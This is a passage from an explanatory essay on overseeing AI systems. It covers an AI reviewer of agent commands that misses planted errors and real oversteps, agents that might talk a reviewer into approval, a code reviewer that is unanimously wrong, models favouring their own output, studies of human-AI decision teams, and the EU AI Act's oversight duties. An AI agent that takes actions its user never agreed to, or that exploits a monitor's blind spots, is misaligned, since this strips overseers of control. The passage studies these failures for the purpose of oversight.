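A study with planted errors measures how often the reviewer misses those errors, which may differ from the second factor. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands and 17% of the real oversteps, although these results come from different versions and the second sample is small. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. An agent that misreads a request in the same way will attempt the actions that such a reviewer excuses. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which keeps the agent from talking it into approving something, but both can still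 make the same mistake about what the user agreed to.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a small example from code review. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, but for bugs that required knowledge of a particular business or field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In all five runs on one function, Claude raised the same irrelevant concern and declared the faulty code correct, so a vote across the runs would have been unanimous and wrong. Using models from other developers helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and people's errors probably differ more. An AI reviewer may also overrate work like its own, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

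Accuracy scores don't measure accountability. A company can discipline a human reviewer who approves a bad command, and a court can question them. The software engineer Addy Osmani reports that teams use AI for a first look at new code but still require a person to sign it off. This requirement doesn't by itself make the code safer. If the person approves nearly everything, the signature mainly determines who gets the blame. The employer or the developer of the AI system could also take responsibility without a person approving every command. Deciding who should answer for mistakes is a legal and political matter that a study can inform but not settle.

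### When a person has the last word

Many organizations want to use AI and leave the final decision to a person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

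This is a problem for human oversight, because it suggests that a person with the final say over a more accurate system will often overrule it wrongly. But the experiments may have elicited people's judgment poorly. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that most of them gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI, and reports that human–AI combinations did relatively better when participants learned the outcomes of their decisions. Average accuracy in ordinary decisions is also a different goal from preventing a rare disaster.

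People can contribute to a decision without making it themselves. Researchers at the Max Planck Society pooled separate diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models on more than 2,100 written cases, and groups that included both were the most accurate. Pooling helps because people and models make different mistakes, and it doesn't require anyone to notice when a model is wrong.

Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. He also found that the policies create a false sense of security, which helps governments justify using flawed algorithms and shift the blame to front-line staff. Green proposed that an agency should first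 have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it. Under his proposal, the public could then review the agency's case.

Green's proposal makes good elicitation more important. Much of the evidence that people oversee algorithms badly comes from experiments. Hullman and colleagues found that most of the studies they examined hadn't given participants enough information to work out the best answer. An agency that tested its own staff, with their real training and workload, would learn more.

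The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that something is wrong
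- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

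These requirements do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties whose dates the European Commission proposed to change. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments are now in force. They postpone the duties for high-risk systems like the hiring and credit examples from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

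Once Article 14 applies, an employer couldn't justify removing its recruiters with a study in which an AI reviewer beat them, because the law requires oversight by people. The employer could add the AI reviewer as a second check. A study of the recruiters would still matter, since the law also requires oversight to be effective. If they stopped only 14% of planted errors under their normal working conditions, the employer would find it hard to argue that its oversight was effective.
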